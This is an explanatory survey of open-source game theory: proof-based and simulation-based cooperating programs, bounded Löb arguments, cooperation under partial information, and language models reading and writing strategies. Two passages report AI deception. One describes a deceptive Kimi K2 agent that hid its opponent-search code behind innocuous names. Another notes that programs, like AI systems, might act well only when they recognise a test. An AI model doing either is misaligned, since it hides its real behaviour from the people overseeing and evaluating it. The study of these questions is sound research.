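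CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") reverses bounded FairBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise it cooperates. It seems nicer than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Yet two copies of CupodBot defect against each other once k is large enough, as their unbounded counterparts do. In the proof, p[k] now stands for "CupodBot with budget k defects against its copy".

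Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations. Two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then show each other how they make decisions, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so both defect. Institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings should therefore first adopt a policy like FairBot's, which is to cooperate once they know that the other side will.

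A more elaborate program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Its rule looks like a sensible precaution against being exploited, and in 2022 Critch and colleagues mistakenly gave mutual cooperation as the answer to an exercise, marked "easy", about its match against CooperateBot.

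DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects shows that the "if" part is false, so adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of the whole statement. Finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. The prediction that it defects is therefore self-fulfilling, and by the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Critch had already reported a bounded program called IndignationBot that defects against CooperateBot and every other opponent.

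CIMCIC has almost the same form as DIMCID but behaves as its designers intended. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that CIMCIC defects would make that statement provable too, and CIMCIC would then cooperate, so a sound system has no such proof short enough for it to find. Critch and colleagues show that CIMCIC is unexploitable and that, with large budgets, it cooperates both with its copy and with bounded FairBot. DIMCID and CIMCIC would be hard to tell apart by intuition, which is a good reason to have a machine check such arguments.

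### A concrete proof system, checked by machine

The published proof of the bounded Löb theorem had a gap. According to Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while auditing a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for a specific proof system instead of assuming the system's properties. Their system consists of Peano arithmetic, two symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

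The hardest assumption to replace was that a proof can be checked in a constant multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols that grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This is enough because the argument only needs to check proofs that are tiny compared with k.

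The researchers formalised everything in Lean in about two months, producing about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on how much computation checking takes. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. Lean checks the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. A sceptical reader still has to confirm that the definitions mean what they should, but only ten need checking, apart from those in an existing library of mathematical logic.

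Duclaux and colleagues then examined 12 programs, which form 78 pairs if one counts each program against its own copy. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. (They also study programs that know only part of their opponent's code.)

### Bounded FairBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that bounded FairBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. They saw that symmetry might help, since exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. However, this exchange leaves the proof checker unchanged, and in an arbitrary proof system, a statement about cooperation might have a short proof while the corresponding statement about defection has only a long one.

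The axiom about the two action symbols removes this difficulty. Because it does not specify which symbol stands for 0, exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So if bounded FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, the exchanged program finds the matching proof that the exchanged opponent defects. Exchanging the actions in both programs therefore exchanges the actions they choose.

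Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns the match between bounded FairBot and CupodBot into the same match with the players' places reversed. The two must therefore act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1. This holds at every budget, although the proof depends on a system that treats the two action symbols alike.

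FairBot exploits CupodBot, though it is not designed to. CupodBot cooperates, and FairBot would have cooperated too if it had found a proof of this within its budget. It finds none because CupodBot cooperates only when its own search fails.

### Proving that a search failed

A successful search is easy to certify by presenting the proof it found. Certifying that a search failed requires showing that no proof of up to k symbols works, which can take more than k symbols.

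Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So AntiBot defects, but there is no proof of this in k symbols or fewer. If every failed search of budget k had a certificate of at most k symbols, this one would too, and the certificate would provide the proof that AntiBot failed to find.

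AntiBot is an artificial case, but the same problem affects ordinary-looking matches. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates with every other program. Bounded FairBot isn't CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If that proof fits within FairBot's limit, both cooperate and each scores 2. If it doesn't, FairBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

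Nobody knows which of these happens. Both programs in these matches have the same budget k, so the answer depends on whether FairBot can prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. A FairBot with a much larger budget than its opponent could do this, because the failure of any particular search is a finite fact that the system can eventually prove.

Duclaux and colleagues trace it to what they call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent system can't prove Con(n) for all n at once, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because this takes only a finite check. The problem is how long the shortest such proof must be. A proof that listed and rejected every string of up to n symbols would be vastly longer than n symbols. Results by Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák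 in 1986 show that even the shortest proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

Con(n) is linked to failed searches because a contradiction proves everything. If the system had a contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of whatever the program was looking for, and the search would have succeeded. A proof that the search failed therefore also shows that there is no contradiction of about that length. So if FairBot can find such a proof within its budget, Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. All nine undecided pairs depend on this problem, including CupodBot against CIMCIC, a match that Critch and colleagues left open with three possible outcomes. All three are still possible, but it is now clear that the answer to this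 problem would decide between them.

### PrudentBot on a budget

Unlike FairBot, PrudentBot does not cooperate with CooperateBot, because it also requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited computing power exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that uses the same proof system and budget for both checks, and worked out how it does against 14 programs, including a copy of itself.

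When bounded PrudentBot plays against its copy, it has to prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot. The copy would defect because it would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot again needs a proof that a search fails. Unbounded PrudentBot runs this check in PA+1, which is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. That axiom covers proofs of every length, so the same solution might work for bounded programs, but Duclaux and colleagues have all their programs use the same proof system.

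The table gives the payoff of the program on the left, for large and equal budgets. Where there are two values, the first applies if the certificate for the failed search exceeds the budget, and the second if it fits.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Bounded FairBot | CupodBot | Bounded PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 or 0 |
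| **Bounded PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 3 or 0 | 0 or 2 |

If the certificates don't fit within the computing budget, bounded PrudentBot achieves mutual cooperation with none of the 14 programs. It still exploits CooperateBot and can't be exploited itself, but two copies of it earn nothing, while two copies of bounded FairBot earn 2 each. If the certificates do fit, it cooperates with its copy, with bounded FairBot and with CIMCIC. PrudentBot was the better program when computing power was unlimited, but it may lose this advantage when computing power is limited.

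FairBot's own prospects depend less on the open question. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including bounded FairBot, DefectBot and CupodBot, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. When they assumed that the certificates don't fit, all 1,000 populations, each with a random starting mix, ended in full cooperation, and bounded FairBot survived in every one. When they assumed that the certificates do fit, 959 populations ended in full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium either way, and the result could change with other programs. When they added two more, one of which cooperates with everyone except bounded FairBot, the share that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent, again assuming that the certificates don't fit.

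### What cooperation costs

The running time of an alphabetical search grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 characters. Oesterheld regards these long running times as a reason for programs to run each other's code instead of searching for proofs about it.

Critch and colleagues answer that the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. That requires somebody to have the proof already, and its details vary with how each program is written. Two systems that meet for the first time would need a search guided well enough to find the proof for that particular pair. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary computer could run two bounded FairBots to mutual cooperation with existing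 proof software, but left open how much the two programs could differ.

The Lean formalization doesn't test this conjecture. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do without running the searches, which are finite but impractically large. They show that a short enough proof of cooperation exists, but they don't write it out or give the budget at which cooperation begins. The owners of two bounded FairBots with budgets of, say, a trillion symbols therefore can't tell from the theorem whether their programs will cooperate.

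The proved bound on checking guarantees little. The intermediate budget g must be at least the number of binary digits in k. If checking takes as many as g¹⁶ symbols, the result fits within k only when k is above roughly 3 × 10³², far more symbols than any computer could store. The exponent of 16 is only an upper limit, however. If checking takes a constant multiple of the proof's length, as Critch and colleagues assume for realistic proof systems, the threshold could be much lower, but it would still depend on constants that nobody has worked out.

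In September 2026, Levine posed a general question: if a proof system proves □P → P in k symbols, so that Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of P, how long can the shortest proof of P be, given k and the length of P? A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He also asks what the explicit threshold is for two copies of bounded FairBot, and whether such thresholds grow only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. As a first step, he suggests running a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

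The November paper proves cooperation in a specific system, which was part of Levine's problem, but does not compute the threshold. No later answer appears to have been published by early December 2026.

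## Running the other program instead of proving things about it

A program could avoid the computation that proofs require by running its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. Suppose the program runs its opponent against itself and then copies the opponent's move. This works well if only one player submits such a program. The program matches whatever the other player does, so the other player does best to cooperate.

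If both players submit a program that starts by running the other player's program, neither program ever acts. Program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on, and each run has to wait for the one inside it to finish. Two FairBots avoid this regress because neither runs the other.

### Cooperating at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

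Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.05. Program 1 has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs program 2, which has the same chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs program 1, and so on. With probability 1, some run eventually cooperates without running the other program. The run that called it copies that move, as does every earlier run, back to program 1. Program 2 starts a separate chain with the same result, so both programs cooperate and each earns 2. The average chain is 1/ε = 20 runs long, including the first. About 0.6 per cent of chains are longer than 100 runs.

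Against DefectBot, grounded FairBot cooperates only when it does so outright. DefectBot therefore earns 3ε on average, and grounded FairBot loses ε.

| ε | Average runs when two copies meet | DefectBot's average payoff | Grounded FairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. Unlike FairBot, it is never completely unexploitable.

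An opponent might also defect only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *p*, grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. On the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the opponent earns 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p* on average. If ε is below 2/3, this increases with *p*, and the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. Two copies of grounded FairBot are therefore a program equilibrium. If ε is above 2/3, grounded FairBot cooperates without checking its opponent so often that the opponent earns more by defecting.

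The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright is like the first round, and each simulation is like a later one, although the players play only once. Oesterheld shows how to convert strategies of this kind into programs for other two-player games, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

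Grounded FairBot ignores how its opponent's code is written, so an extra space in the code makes no difference. It can also deal with opponents that are very hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, where it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output.

### Three or more players

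If grounded FairBot has two opponents and simulates both, each run starts an average of 1.9 more runs when ε = 0.05. New runs start faster than old ones end, and Cooper and colleagues calculate that there is only about a 5 per cent chance that they all eventually finish.

The program could pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. This is enough in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody. It fails in games where a player has to punish one particular defector, because a simulation that shows player 2 defecting doesn't reveal whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

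Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before 0.02, so the program simulates two earlier rounds:

1. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list from 0.02 onwards. The first number is already below ε, so they all act immediately.
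2. It runs them all again on the list from 0.31 onwards. They now simulate the first round themselves and respond to it.
3. It chooses its own action after seeing both rounds, and so can tell who defected first.

The runs still multiply with every extra round, but most of them are duplicates. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

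### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The results depend on whether the players' programs all receive the same list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list, their programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that compare texts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishment can limit a player to 0, so mutual cooperation is one of these outcomes. In another, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, giving them average payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4 respectively.

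To get these results, the players have to agree in advance on a common source of random numbers and a value of ε, and they may have to punish anyone whose program uses private random numbers. When Filan raised this in his interview with Oesterheld, Oesterheld agreed that needing this much prior agreement was a drawback compared with his original program. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the theorem no longer guarantees the outcome.

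Vojta Kovařík and colleagues, whose work Cooper and colleagues summarise, instead give the players a shared device that simulates all of them together. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players have such a device too, and so on. This also makes the full range of outcomes possible. Kovařík and colleagues have also studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

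Without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, each of the three gets 9, whatever the third does.

The other two therefore both have to hire the lawyer to deter a defector. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two simulate pirate 1 with random numbers of their own, so each detects a defection at most three quarters of the time, and not necessarily when the other does or when pirate 1 really defects. If each hires the lawyer with probability 3/4, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. Punishing by defecting doesn't deter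 pirate 1 either. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate each other can't sustain full cooperation here, provided that they don't punish by refusing to halt.

This problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Punishments then add up even when the punishers don't act together, and Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the full range of outcomes. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, because lending lowers the lender's payoff by 1 and raises the borrower's by 3, whatever the borrower does. The problem would arise in bargains where a punishment works only if several parties carry it out together.

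Nobody has fully worked out which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers, even for two players. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 then gains by keeping everything a quarter of the time. The money arrives with probability 0.75 and is worth $3 on average to player 2, so player 2 earns an average of $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1's program instead requires two independent simulations to return $4, the same strategy earns player 2 only about $1.69, and always returning $4 is best. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed for the general case can't sustain this outcome. It works here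 because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, so player 1's program can run it any number of times.

### When a simulator meets a prover

Two developers who both wanted cooperation might choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that grounded FairBot and FairBot nevertheless cooperate with each other. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with grounded FairBot" and G the statement "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves each of these lines:

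1. □G → F. This is FairBot's rule.
2. F → G. If FairBot cooperates, grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying it.
3. □G → G. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. G. Löb's theorem gives this.

FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates, and so does grounded FairBot. The proof in PA has to cover a program that acts randomly, but Oesterheld makes this easy by treating the random numbers as part of the program's input. The proof then has only two cases: inputs that trigger outright cooperation and inputs that don't.

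CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", also cooperates with grounded FairBot. It doesn't need Löb's theorem, because line 2, with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, is already the statement it has to prove.

The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes it to require only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is 0.9, this PrudentBot cooperates with a grounded FairBot whose ε is 0.05 but defects against one whose ε is 0.2. Any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of them.

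The result assumes unlimited proof searches. Oesterheld thinks this assumption matters little for his purposes, but it could matter a lot for running time. Grounded FairBot usually has to run FairBot, including its whole proof search, to copy its action. A system that simulates its opponent therefore still has to run a proof search if the opponent relies on one.

### Running time

Critch and colleagues think that a proof search that tries mutual cooperation first can be more efficient than simulation. The proof settles at once the whole circle of programs reasoning about each other, while a simulation has to go through it run by run. Filan similarly says that the proof takes the same time however cautious the players are, but the simulation takes longer as ε gets smaller.

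Oesterheld agrees that long chains of simulations are wasteful, but suggests that a clever compiler (software that translates a program into machine instructions) could shorten them. When two grounded FairBots meet, the compiler could work out that the chain always ends in cooperation and skip the simulations. Filan points out that such a compiler is itself checking for some proofs, but it would look only for a few specific patterns, so it would not need a general proof search.

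For two simple programs that are easy to analyse, Critch and colleagues are probably right. In other cases, the amount of computation needed is easier to predict for simulation, which takes about 1/ε runs, than for a proof search. But each run includes any other computation the programs do before deciding. If two AI systems each spent an hour analysing a proposed bargain before checking the other side, a chain of 20 runs would take 20 hours, unless they could reuse the analysis.

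Long chains also cause trouble when an opponent has a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot can cooperate with grounded FairBot, but it defects if the chain takes too long. A comment under the post suggests giving programs a fixed number of computing steps, some of which they could pass on to the programs they simulate.

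### Unconditional cooperators

Unlike PrudentBot, grounded FairBot never exploits CooperateBot, and it is hard to build a simulating program that does. Such a program would need a second simulation to find out how the opponent treats DefectBot, and this could make the number of runs multiply again. According to *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an opponent can also always detect a test run against a program that, like DefectBot, ignores its opponent, and can respond differently than it would in the real game. Grounded FairBot avoids this problem because its simulation shows the opponent the program it is really playing.

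Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. In Filan's interview, he imagines a player who chooses at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Any program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation. He thinks that someone who knows the theory might submit CooperateBot for a reason like this, but that in an ordinary tournament it is more likely to be a beginner's mistake, and worth exploiting.

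### What each side has to disclose

A program that relies on simulation only has to be able to run its opponent, while one that relies on proof needs the opponent's source code in a form it can analyse. Oesterheld mentions a version of the game in which players can run each other's programs but can't read them. This might suit an AI developer that wants to keep its code secret, though Cooper and colleagues' programs would also have to control the random numbers that the other program receives.

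This secrecy is limited, because anyone who can run a program against opponents they choose can find out how it would respond to offers and threats its owner never expected. A simulation also provides weaker information than a proof, because it shows what the program did with one set of random numbers, while a proof can cover all of them. Both methods require access to the complete program in some form, whereas cooperation based on similarity needs only a measure of how alike the two programs are.

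## Cooperation on partial knowledge of the other program

Two AI systems may have to deal with each other without exchanging complete programs, because a developer wants to keep its code secret or because the code is too large for the other side to analyse. Each system might then know only how the other did on a set of tests, or which company trained it. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. Their model reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when the signal never varies, and to the program game when the signal identifies the opponent exactly.

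### Deviations that nobody notices

A signal can't support cooperation if players can change what their programs do without changing the signal. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it was going to submit and whatever signal that program would receive, it could get any action it likes from a substitute that looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, a program equilibrium can only produce outcomes that are already Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. The argument goes as follows:

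1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which player 1's program plays *a* and player 2's plays *b*.
2. Let *x* be the action that earns player 1 the most against *b* in the ordinary game.
3. Player 1 has a substitute program that plays *x* here and looks the same to player 2's program.
4. If player 1 submits the substitute, player 2's program receives the same signal as before and still plays *b*. Player 1 then earns whatever *x* earns against *b*.
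5. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, the switch can't raise player 1's payoff. So *a* already does as well against *b* as *x* does.
6. The same argument applies to player 2. Each action is therefore a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to everything, so both players defect.

Suppose one data centre shows the other only how its program handled a thousand sample requests. The first centre's owner could write a program that lends on those requests and refuses all others, and its test results would look the same as a cooperative program's. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a real request from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI developers face the same concern when a system can recognise that it is being evaluated.

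The theorem covers equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, but not those in which a player picks its program at random. It also implies that what a signal is about matters more than how much information it contains. A signal could reveal a program's author, length and programming language and still leave both players defecting, if none of these limits what the program can do.

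### Eight programs and a threshold

The theorem doesn't establish how much transparency is enough when some deviations are visible. Duclaux and colleagues explored this with a fixed set of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot, CupodBot and four that run their opponent against fixed partners. One of the four, TitForTatBot, plays whatever its opponent plays against CooperateBot.

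Each program receives a belief, which assigns each of the eight programs a probability of being the opponent. The true opponent gets the highest probability, and programs closer to it get higher probabilities than those further away. In the behavioural version of the experiment, two programs are close if they act alike against most of the eight. In the syntactic version, they are close if their source code has a similar structure.

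A caution level sets how sure a program must be before it cooperates. At caution 0.8, bounded FairBot cooperates if the candidates that provably cooperate with it have a combined probability of at least 0.8. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one candidate, drawn at random using the probabilities in the program's belief, would remove on average. It ranges from 0, where all eight candidates are equally likely, to 1, where the belief is certain and correct.

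The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, universal defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, though mutual defection remains one at every level, including full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations with these signals, and every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Most of those below it ended in defection. The rest, in three narrow bands of low transparency, kept cycling, with mutual cooperation in about a fifth of encounters.

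The jump is so sharp partly because each program in the experiment either meets its caution level or doesn't, so a small rise in transparency changes nothing until it brings some program up to its level. At caution 1 the result is almost automatic, since any belief short of certainty leaves some probability on DefectBot.

The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other settings. The true opponent always has the highest probability, so a program that picked the likeliest candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency above 0. The thresholds therefore reflect the caution rule as much as the information available. They also depend on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that a search has failed. This is an unsolved question, and Duclaux and colleagues assume that the program can't. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for more cautious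 programs it also appears in separate bands at low transparency.

The small library is a more serious limit. A player who wants to defect unnoticed has only seven other programs to choose from, and may find no good lookalike among them. Outside the experiment, the player could write one. With only partial knowledge, bounded FairBot also loses its guarantee against exploitation. Its proofs about each candidate are still correct, but the real opponent may be one of the candidates that defect.

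### Seeing only how alike the programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program sees only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

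If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player earns 2. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2, so player 1's program cooperates when the noise is at most 0.6, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and player 2's cooperates 80 per cent of the time. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so player 1 now earns 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8. Player 1 can't lower its threshold without making the programs less similar, and it loses more from player 2's reduced cooperation than it gains by defecting more often.

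Full cooperation is one equilibrium, but so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.4, both programs cooperate 40 per cent of the time and each player earns 0.8. If both thresholds are 0 or less, both programs always defect. The equilibria also depend on the kind of noise. If it follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only 2, the equilibrium thresholds are equal and no higher than the middle of the curve, so the programs cooperate at most half of the time.

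Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of the difference between programs, showing the players a single number, even just a yes-or-no signal, can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what the other could hold it down to. But the measure in their proof checks whether a player submitted exactly the agreed program, much as CliqueBot does, so whoever computes the signal has to know the whole program, even though the players don't. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the number, or that two agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

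More natural measures of similarity narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose the game treats both players alike, each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, and no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does. With two further conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Full transparency doesn't narrow the outcomes in this way, because it also makes many unequal bargains possible.

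It is less clear whether learning systems would find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. The researchers then ran 28 trials in which each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. Twenty-six of these trials ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after practising but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

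The theorem about undetectable deviations also applies to cooperation based on similarity. If a measure compares two systems on ordinary requests, a player could add a rule to defect only in one rare, valuable case. The measured difference would hardly change, and neither would the other side's behaviour. Two copies of one model may be alike in nearly every respect, but their owners could give them different secret instructions.

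### Language models that read and write programs

A person can often read a short program and say what it will do without proving anything. Early attempts to automate this went badly. In 2013, members of LessWrong held a tournament in which programs received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored that code and played at random. A successor tournament in 2014 gave programs a safe way to run their opponents, so they didn't have to interpret the code.

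Language models can do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and still scored 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Some weaker models did worse than a coin toss when they had to answer immediately, but improved when they could reason first. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

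In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents built on it each submitted a program and watched the programs play a ten-round match. Each agent then read its opponent's code and wrote a new program for the next match, for ten matches in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

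The cooperative agents did somewhat worse than the others, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to hide a search through its opponent's likely replies behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move". It left the decoy out of the finished program but kept the search, under bland names such as "score_after".

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. This makes the experiment weak evidence about single-round cooperation, because a program in a ten-round match can reward and punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code.

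The same limit applies to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test of similarity, in which every program faced another that was meant to cooperate. They had DeepSeek-V3 write pairs of programs independently, with instructions to cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar or cooperative. Over ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. CliqueBot would have defected throughout unless the two texts happened to match. The instructions also suggested that a program might trust code of fewer than five lines, which would include a two-line program that always defects.

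In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, o4-mini, read the partner's program before play began. They used programs because one neural network can't practically take another of similar size as input, whereas a language model can read a program that does the same job as the network. After reading the program, o4-mini writes a reply to it and revises the reply using the scores and error messages from trial games. The two sides take turns writing and revising their replies.

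Lin and colleagues tried this on three games in which both players choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. In one game, each player receives 11 for the best pair of actions but loses 30 for some mismatches. The programs reached the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. In a harder game, where two agents must meet on a grid to collect food, some individual attempts came close to the best known score, but average performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. Lin and colleagues don't compare these results with those of other methods. Because the players shared the same interests, neither had a reason to deceive the other, so the results bear more on coordination than on trust.

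In Glass's 2026 experiment, each player's strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, can split a sum equally or keep all of it. A language model reads both players' documents to work out what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass compared nine strategies, with each acting as dictator towards all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

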